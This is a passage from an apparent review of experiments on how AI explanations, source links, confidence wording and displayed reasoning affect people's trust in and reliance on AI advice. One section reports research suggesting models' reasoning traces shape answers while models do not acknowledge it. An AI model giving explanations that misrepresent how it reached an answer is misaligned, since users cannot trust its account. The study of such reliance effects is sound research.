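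In an earlier experiment, reported in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) asked 39 people to critique an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a narrative or as a set of questions and answers. The format affected what people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were. According to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, another page on Anik's website, the questions and answers led to more precise criticism and a greater sense of control, but people looked up only what they already suspected and missed problems they hadn't thought to ask about. This claim needs some caution because the site's account of the later experiment was unreliable, but it describes a plausible weakness of any disclosure that users see only when they ask.

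### Examples and warnings before use

In the skin-lesion study described earlier, Ventura and colleagues tested whether an introduction to an AI system could calibrate people's trust in it. The researchers knew how accurate the system was. Their 418 British participants saw 15 pictures, each with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score based on how closely the picture resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy from 0 to 100.

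Before they began, everyone learned how to recognise suspicious moles, how the display worked and how accurate the system was overall. The rest of the introduction differed between five groups:

| Group | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions in which the system was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions in which it was unconfident |
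| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction |

The limitations group had just seen how easily the system's predictions could change. It was the only group whose ratings of individual predictions differed reliably from those of the low-information group and, perhaps surprisingly, its ratings were higher. Its average trust was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the low-information group, and its estimates of the system's accuracy were also about six points higher.

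The warning itself may not have caused this. The full-disclosure group saw everything except the warning, and its average trust of about 71 did not differ reliably from that of the limitations group. The two example predictions may therefore account for much of the difference, or people may have trusted the system more because they had learned more about it.

The limitations group's calibration also differed from the low-information group's, but only on some measures. Ventura and colleagues compared ratings of trust and estimated accuracy with six benchmarks, including overall accuracy, accuracy on the 15 cases and recall (the share of melanomas that the system detected). The two groups' calibration differed reliably on three of the benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. A general trust questionnaire after the task showed no reliable difference once the researchers accounted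 for people's existing inclination to trust AI and other characteristics.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation between participants came from the introduction and how much from the cases they saw. Each participant received one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system was more accurate on some sets than on others.

| Measure | Variation in ratings: set of cases | Variation in ratings: added by introduction | Variation in calibration: set of cases | Variation in calibration: added by introduction |
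|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust in predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy of predictions | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience influenced people far more than the introduction did, and that participants seemed to notice differences in the quality of the predictions. The calibration figures don't establish this. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people whose set was 70% accurate would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set was 50% accurate would be off by 20 points. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in quality. The variation in the ratings themselves is a better guide to what people noticed. For judgments of individual predictions, the cases and the introduction each explained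 a similarly small share of that variation.

The 31% figure still matters in practice. If people's trust hardly responds to what a system does, whether that trust is calibrated will depend mainly on which cases they happen to see, even if an introduction sets it at the right level for the average case.

Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but their statistical models of how it changed over time did not produce reliable results. They did not tell participants the true diagnoses, so people who trusted a wrong prediction never found out it was wrong. Participants could judge the predictions only from the system's scores and maps and what they had learned about moles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who later discover whether an AI system was right, as the father usually would.

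Participants only gave ratings and did not accept or reject any predictions, so the effect on reliance is unknown. The ratings of trust and estimated accuracy had a correlation of 0.87, so they hardly count as separate evidence. Participants also read the introductions under better conditions than an app could offer. They were paid, spent an average of 34 minutes on the study, and had to answer questions about the instructions before continuing. But even the low-information group received a lot of information, which left less for the fuller introductions to add. A fuller introduction might make more difference to people who would otherwise know nothing about the system.

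### Deeper layers during the decision

The car-price experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured reliance. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers separately varied whether participants received an explanation in words.

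The researchers expected the extra layer to help most when the assessments disagreed, because it would reveal a conflict that the combined advice hid. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions, but seeing agreement made them more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had chosen cars for which the system was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct.

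The test was somewhat artificial because the researchers had deliberately made agreement between the system's parts useless as a sign of reliability. In real systems, disagreement often does indicate a less reliable answer, so participants who were reassured by agreement were following a sensible rule. Their indifference to disagreement is more worrying, because outside the experiment it could lead them to ignore a useful warning. The researchers propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, with a label explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. This might help because the assessments would appear automatically, without users having to suspect a problem first, but the proposal still needs testing.

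*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the user's level of trust to decide when to show an explanation. The researchers reasoned that people who distrust an AI system may dismiss good advice, and that an explanation would make them consider it more carefully. People who already trust the system don't need that encouragement, and a long, plausible explanation may lead them to accept a wrong answer. The researchers therefore predicted that showing supporting explanations only when trust is low would reduce under-reliance without raising over-reliance by as much, and would work better than showing them every time. But a system that shows supporting explanations whenever trust is low will also show them when the distrust is justified, so designers would need to check that over-reliance didn't rise.

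The effect of an explanation can also depend on what the reader knows. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants whether they knew the answer to each problem, might be able to work it out, or could not solve it. People who knew the answer could check the AI's prediction without help, and they did very well when they saw a summary of its reasoning. People who were unsure whether they could solve the problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a succinct explanation. A short first layer may therefore be most misleading for people who can't check the answer themselves, and they are also the least likely to see a reason to read further.

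## Effects of explanations on AI-assisted decisions

Few researchers have varied the depth or order of explanations, but many have tested whether people decide better when an AI system explains its advice at all. In the usual experiment, a model predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and a person makes the final decision. Some participants see only the prediction, while others also see an explanation of it. These experiments in effect test one layer of a disclosure under favourable conditions, because the explanation is on the screen when people need it. An explanation that doesn't help under these conditions is unlikely to help more when people have to click a link to see it.

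### Accuracy with and without explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that gives more weight to more precise results. The outcome was the share of decisions between two options, such as "repay" or "default", that people got right. Individual scores vary more on some tasks than on others, so Haag divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures this variation.

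| Comparison | Participants | Average difference (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In the used-car experiment described earlier, the standard deviation of participants' scores was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.52 would be about six percentage points and an effect of 0.09 about one. A company could truthfully advertise that people decide much better with "explainable AI" than without it, but nearly all of that benefit seems to come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations.

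Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or participants excluded after the experiment began. In the low-risk studies, explanations added only 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The four high-risk studies showed a gain of 0.28. Haag also graded fairly leniently, counting a study as low-risk if its only weakness was that the researchers had published no plan in advance.

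The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Explanations that showed which features had influenced the prediction added 0.11, those that showed similar cases added 0.07, and those that described what would have changed the prediction added nothing (−0.02). These differences could easily be due to chance.

Most of the explanations in these studies seem to have had much the same small effect, although Haag thinks the benefit depends heavily on how well an explanation suits the task. An average near zero could also result from some explanations helping a lot and others doing harm. But when Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons with AI alone, the average barely changed and little variation remained beyond what chance would produce. However, removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may include explanations that really worked.

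The accuracy of users' decisions is also a poor guide to calibration, which Haag lists among the outcomes the analysis doesn't capture. Suppose an AI system is right in 75 of 100 cases. A user who accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones makes 70 correct decisions. If an explanation leads her to accept 56 of the right answers and reject 14 of the wrong ones, she still makes 70 correct decisions, although she has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

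### Why trust might rise more than accuracy

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, most of which measured trust by questionnaire, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.2 would still correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's 0.09 for accuracy.

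Explanations that persuade people without informing them would produce this pattern. Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of the AI's right advice and an extra 5% of its wrong advice. People would then make 2.5 more correct decisions per hundred if the AI is right 75% of the time, one more if it is right 60% of the time, and no more if it is right half the time. Trust could rise by the same amount in all three cases.

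These findings have less worrying interpretations. People may have trusted the systems too little at first and been right to trust them more. Trust may also mainly affect whether people use a system at all, which an experiment can't show if the advice appears automatically. The two meta-analyses also cover different sets of studies, so the people whose trust rose were mostly different from those whose accuracy hardly changed.

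Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaires, because people who like a system tend to rate everything about it highly. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an experiment on car prices by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, participants' ratings of the AI's transparency had a correlation of 0.77 with their ratings of its competence. The researchers also randomly chose who received explanations, and receiving one had a correlation of only 0.10 with the same competence ratings. If many of the 90 studies compared one rating with another, even 0.2 may exaggerate how much explanations increase trust.

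### Explanations without content

A placebic explanation is phrased as a reason but gives no information. For example, the symptom checker could display the message "We recommend staying at home because our AI has analysed your answers." *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues as evidence that placebic explanations can increase trust.

This is the closest experimental test of ritual disclosure, because people receive an uninformative text. But the finding is about trust, and people who trust a system more after reading it may still reject the system's wrong advice as often as before.

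The result also suggests that a company testing a summary page should compare it both with no page and with a page of the same length that contains no useful facts. If the company makes only the first comparison and finds that trust rises, the mere presence of a page may be responsible.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar control group. In it, 208 crowd workers assessed an AI system's verdicts on claims taken from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a passage of text and a percentage showing how certain the system was, and participants could open two pieces of evidence in the same window. For some participants, the text gave reasons for the verdict or for the system's level of certainty, while for the control group it only restated the verdict and percentage in words.

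People who received reasons used the evidence less often than people who received the empty text, so the content of an explanation affected whether people checked. The explanations summarised parts of the evidence, so readers may have had less need to open it, or a fluent summary may have satisfied people who should have looked further. Participants did turn to the evidence when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Because everyone received some text, the experiment can't show whether empty text also discourages checking.

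### Accepting more advice, right and wrong

The used-car experiment tested directly whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the AI's advice was right for 12 of them, according to three car experts. Sixty people received each version of the advice:

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
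| Overall advice | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall advice, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate assessments. The researchers describe this as an increase in "appropriate reliance", but they measured it by the accuracy of final decisions. On average, explanations increased the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. This small fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the rise that would be expected if explanations had helped people notice errors.

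Splitting the advice into separate assessments had a clearer drawback. People followed more of the right advice (74.7% rather than 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% rather than 41.9%), and both changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. When the two assessments of a car agreed, the share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both assessments came from the same language model, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

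People who saw everything accepted 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice than people who saw the least. This improved their accuracy by 5.1 points, but only because the AI was right three times out of four. If people had changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right half the time, they would have gained 0.6 points, and with one that was right 40% of the time, they would have lost 1.2 points. The same disclosure could therefore harm users of a bad system, who need it most, while helping users of a good one.

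None of the groups did as well as the AI alone, which scored 75%. Participants overrode its advice in 30.5% of cases, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This result is common: the researchers cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

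Matschak and colleagues tested explanations with a much less accurate AI. Their 200 participants decided whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers had trained a model that was 98% accurate, then altered some of its input data so that the advice was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's classification. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their answers were right.

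Over 12 decisions, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times, which Matschak and colleagues call a negative consultation. They switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only 0.6 times, so taking the advice left them with about 0.4 fewer correct decisions each.

It is less clear that explanations made this worse. The correlations in the paper imply that people who received explanations switched to wrong advice about 0.3 more times, and to right advice about 0.1 more times, than people who did not. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

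The researchers instead base their argument that explanations can be harmful on how participants described the AI afterwards. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decisions, and people with those two beliefs made more harmful switches. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. They conclude that transparency helps people catch errors but also raises trust and shifts responsibility to the machine, and that these effects outweigh the benefit.

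The experiment can't establish whether this is true, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations, not beliefs, and measured the beliefs after the 12 decisions. Someone who had often deferred to the AI might well describe it afterwards as competent and responsible. The researchers also emphasise that the two beliefs predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. Yet the overall association between perceived transparency and switching was almost identical for harmful switches (0.173) and helpful ones (0.174). As in the used-car experiment, people who were more impressed by the AI seem to have accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

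The idea about responsibility still deserves a proper test because it is relevant to how a first layer is worded. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs. The line "It does not replace a doctor" on the symptom checker's opening screen is similar, but it is unknown whether such reminders make people check more carefully.

### Making people decide first

If people accept advice too readily, one remedy is to make that harder. Cognitive forcing requires users to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by recording their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with decisions about nutrition. In their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and the same study's example-based explanations among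 those that had no effect. The review sorts other interventions and conditions in the same way:

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Intervention or condition |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing; explanations that reason from rules to a conclusion; a second opinion; changes to the effort of checking |
| Negative | Harder tasks; a poor impression of the system; people's assessments of their own ability; knowledge of the subject |
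| None | Explanations by example; explanations that show influential features; showing the AI's uncertainty |

The table is useful, but it counts studies without comparing effect sizes, and most entries rest on only one or two studies. It also mixes design choices with factors a designer can't control, such as task difficulty. "No effect" may sometimes mean that a study was too small to detect one.

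Some of the positive results also need qualification. According to the review, Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a general reluctance to accept advice could account for part of the improvement. Second opinions seem to cause such reluctance. The review counts an experiment by Lu and colleagues among its evidence for them, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a finding by Lu and colleagues that a disagreeing second opinion made people rely on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong. This helps people who trust a system too much but harms those who already trust it too little.

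The entry for uncertainty matters most for disclosure, because a warning about a particular answer is a case-level signal. The review bases its "no effect" on a single study. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites several others in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong after learning how likely an answer was to be correct or how uncertain the AI was. It also cites one in which people improved after learning where the AI tended to be accurate. The symptom checker's 70% figure for small children is this kind of information. On balance, signals about reliability have a better record than explanations of how a system reached its answer, though conflicting results make it hard to predict whether a new signal will work.

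Cognitive forcing also demands effort from users. Participants in an experiment are paid to put up with it, but users can abandon an app that annoys them. The parents who had to pass a quiz on a privacy policy disliked it even though they had to do it only once, whereas an app that required users to give their own answer first would do so at every use. Raees and Papangelis don't report how much time the successful interventions took or how much people liked them, so we can't tell from their review which would be worth using outside a laboratory.

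Deciding first also helps only if the user has some basis for deciding. A doctor can examine a child and form a view before consulting the app, then take any disagreement as a reason to look again. The father is using the app because he doesn't know what to do, so his first answer may be little better than a guess.

Asking people to make a decision before they see an AI's advice does not guarantee that they will use the advice well. Researchers asked for a first decision in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, to measure reliance. Participants in Matschak and colleagues' experiment also made first judgments, but they still lost more from the advice than they gained.

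### Explanations that make errors cheap to detect

Defenders of explanations can accept nearly all of these results and reply that most of the explanations tested described how a model reached its answer, which seldom reveals whether the answer is right. The maze study, in which a wrong path visibly crossed a wall, and Fok and Weld's survey of verifiable explanations suggest that explanations work when they make errors easy to see. If so, the average is 0.09 because researchers have mostly tested explanations of the wrong kind.

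The used-car experiment fits this defence. Participants saw an explanation of why the AI assessed a price as reasonable, but it contained no evidence about the car beyond the photographs and specifications they could already see. The researchers also cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see how a model arrived at its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors. They may have concentrated on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case itself.

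The way an explanation presents its reasoning also affects how much effort checking takes. Haag describes a study by Herm in which people classified medical images. They made better decisions, with much less mental effort, when they were told why the AI had chosen one answer over another than when they were given fuller explanations of how the model worked or what would have changed its answer. This supports a short first layer, provided it contains the facts relevant to the decision. Haag relates such results to cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits their task. But Haag's meta-analysis didn't measure fit, so the theory is only a possible explanation for the mixed results.

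Warren and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that people want material they can check. Participants most often named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information. This held whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and whether or not participants had received reasons. In early trials, people focused so much on the evidence that they often ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and, instead of asking whether the claim was true, asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

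This is much deeper engagement than most layered notices get. The evidence was in the same window and concerned the particular claim, and the task was to assess that evidence.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. If trust influenced what they read, the people most likely to accept a mistake were the least likely to look at the evidence that could expose it. Checking the evidence could also fail, because people saw the same documents the AI had used. If those documents were misleading, even a careful reader could reach the same wrong verdict.

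In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models to them. They object that the explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation must be imperfect, because a perfect one would mean the first model was no longer opaque, so users can't know whether the explanation describes what the system actually did. They recommend that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

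Their objection is strongest when someone needs to understand the system itself, for example to find out whether it discriminates. It is weaker for a single decision, because an imperfect account of a model's reasoning can still help the user notice a mistake and confirm it independently. The recommendation would also give users mainly system-level information, such as the symptom checker's error rate for small children.

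## Explanations, sources and warnings in chatbot answers

A chatbot's reply can contain a whole tiered disclosure. Suppose the father asks a general chatbot about his son's fever instead of opening the symptom checker. He gets an answer, some reasons for it, and wording that sounds more or less certain. The reply may also include numbered links to medical websites and a line he can tap to see a summary of the model's reasoning. The bottom of the screen may show a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. This warning is the same under every reply, so it is system-level information. Everything else changes from reply to reply and could in principle help him judge this answer.

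Designers can also put the sources at different depths. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study about signs of accuracy in chatbots, used three examples. In the first, clicking a citation in the text opened a panel with excerpts from the webpage. In the second, clicking highlighted words did the same. In the third, a bubble marked "Researched" under the reply unfolded to show how many sources the chatbot had consulted. The first two would let the father check the one sentence he doubts, but with the bubble he would probably have to work out which source that sentence came from.

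### Reasons written to fit the answer

Users can easily mistake a chatbot's stated reasons for an account of how it reached its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. It correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity, but the explanation it then wrote depended on the instruction. When told to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. When told to explain why it was sure of the same answer, it cited the conservation of momentum.

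In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean an account of why an answer is correct, whether or not the model reached the answer that way. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024, and nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. A few of the more knowledgeable participants rejected that idea outright.

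Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. An item that had appeared in over 99% of answers then appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers and in a minority of DeepSeek-R1's. But users of the best-known chatbots don't see this text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

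### Explanations and links, tested separately

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question too, and half of its answers were wrong, though participants weren't told this. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers generated the text in July and August 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o.

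The last column of the table is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that if Theta had been right 90% of the time, people would still have treated right and wrong answers as they did here.

| Reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if Theta were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
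| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the top row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer often seemed more plausible. They also didn't ask people to decide before seeing Theta's reply, so some of the agreement is coincidence. The comparisons between rows are still fair because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of reply.

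Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which few of the explanations described earlier did. However, chatbot answers nearly always include an explanation, so the effect of adding links to one matters more in practice. Doing so raised agreement with right answers by only 1.7 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 5.9. People still agreed with more than three quarters of the wrong answers, even though the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

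The best kind of reply depends on how often the chatbot errs. Links without an explanation did best in the experiment, but links with an explanation do better once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. Leaving out the explanation would therefore harm users of a chatbot more accurate than that.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained evidence against its own answer. For example, after answering "yes" to the question about Brazil, Theta put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the gap may partly reflect which three questions had them.

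### How often people open the links

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one link in 26% of the replies that contained links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may simply have been more careful, and they still gave Theta's wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time.

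Links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. When Theta's wrong answers had no explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them.

How often people open sources varies widely with the setting. In the earlier sessions, with a researcher on the video call, participants checked sources 64% of the time. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any chatbot, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) recorded what people did at home, including when Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. Only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited, though the researchers counted only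 the first three links. Many of those searches were probably quick look-ups that didn't need checking, but the figure gives an idea of how often people open sources when nobody has asked them to be careful.

If opening a link really raised the chance of spotting a wrong answer by 13 percentage points, the average gain across all users would be about 1.5 points at the ChatGPT rate and about 0.1 points at the Google rate.

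For readers who don't open it, a link is only a sign that sources exist, and it can be misleading. Invented links have become rare, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts them at 1–2% of citations. But a real page can still fail to support the claim beside it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited sources in about 98% of replies, but how often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) mentions an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer only weakly. If the reader doesn't open it, a link that offers only weak support raises trust in much the same way as a placebic explanation.

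One remedy is to move the contents of the second layer into the first. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, marks those the papers don't support, and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, using both this tool and an ordinary version with citations. They trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but edited its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. Noticing and understanding the disclosure evidently wasn't enough to make people edit more when they were short of time and the task was tedious. The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, though, since changing "increases" to "decreases" may correct the only serious mistake on a page.

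### How sure the wording sounds

A chatbot's tone could be a useful case-level signal, because language models can partly predict when they are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues took the probability a model assigned to each possible answer as its confidence. They asked 301 people to estimate, from the text alone, the chance that each answer was right. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and GPT-4o (listed as the smaller GPT-4o mini in the methods section) on trivia.

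They scored the estimates in two ways. For calibration error, they grouped similar estimates, compared each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps. For discrimination, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
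|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (percentage points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Users' estimates, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Users' estimates, wording matched to confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Users' estimates, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Users' estimates, wording matched to confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

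With ordinary explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, though the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Users also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, but the size of this overestimate depends heavily on the error rate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o was right on 63% of questions in the experiment but 85% in a larger sample. As in the skin-lesion study, the same estimates can be badly calibrated on one set of questions and well calibrated on another. Better models could therefore close the calibration gap without any change in what users notice, but they wouldn't make users better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

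Longer explanations made people more confident in the chatbot's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (54%, against 57% with short explanations). The short replies were about nine words long, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and the long ones were around a hundred.

The third row of each block in the table suggests that a simple change of wording would help considerably, although no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. Participants saw answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence. They also chose the confidence cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" covered everything up to 65% confidence and "sure" everything above 75%. Averaged over all the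 cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 65% and calibration error was 20.3 points, still clearly better than with ordinary explanations.

However, matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most people didn't know the subject. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone with another source of advice, like the families who could ring a nurse.

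### Reasoning on display

Published figures on how often people open reasoning summaries are hard to find. Researchers have instead run experiments in which every participant sees the reasoning, and measured its effects.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used science and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but could seldom solve it. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

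| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

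The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people shown the two-sided arguments, and only the one-sided argument increased belief in wrong answers, by about four points. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst (47.3%, against 41% to 44% for the others).

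The study is also too small to rank the explanations. With about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong answers in each group, differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments for and against each answer still looks promising, since the group that saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers and accepted more right ones than the group shown no explanation. But the model will argue against any answer if told to. For one correct answer, it listed possible mistakes, such as mishandling a symmetry or getting a sign wrong, none of which had occurred. Showing both sides can help only if the objections to wrong answers are more convincing, or easier to confirm, than the objections to right ones.

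Participants' sense of having understood was not a reliable sign that they had seen the model's actual reasoning. After each judgment, they said whether the text had helped them see how the model reached its answer, and 83% of those shown the argument written afterwards said yes, compared with 57% of those shown the actual reasoning. A different model had written that argument, so it could not have described how the first one worked.

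*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who knew a crucial fact that the AI lacked, and so had good reason to override it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning therefore persuaded people about as much as extensive reasoning. This doesn't necessarily contradict Steyvers and colleagues' results on length, because their shortest replies gave no reasons at all, and brief reasons may have most of the persuasive effect of longer ones.

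Readers also don't reliably notice when the reasoning is bad. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people who trusted the model more detected fewer of them. They had particular trouble noticing missing steps, which is a problem for reasoning summaries because they have to leave steps out.

### Quiz experts who could see the results

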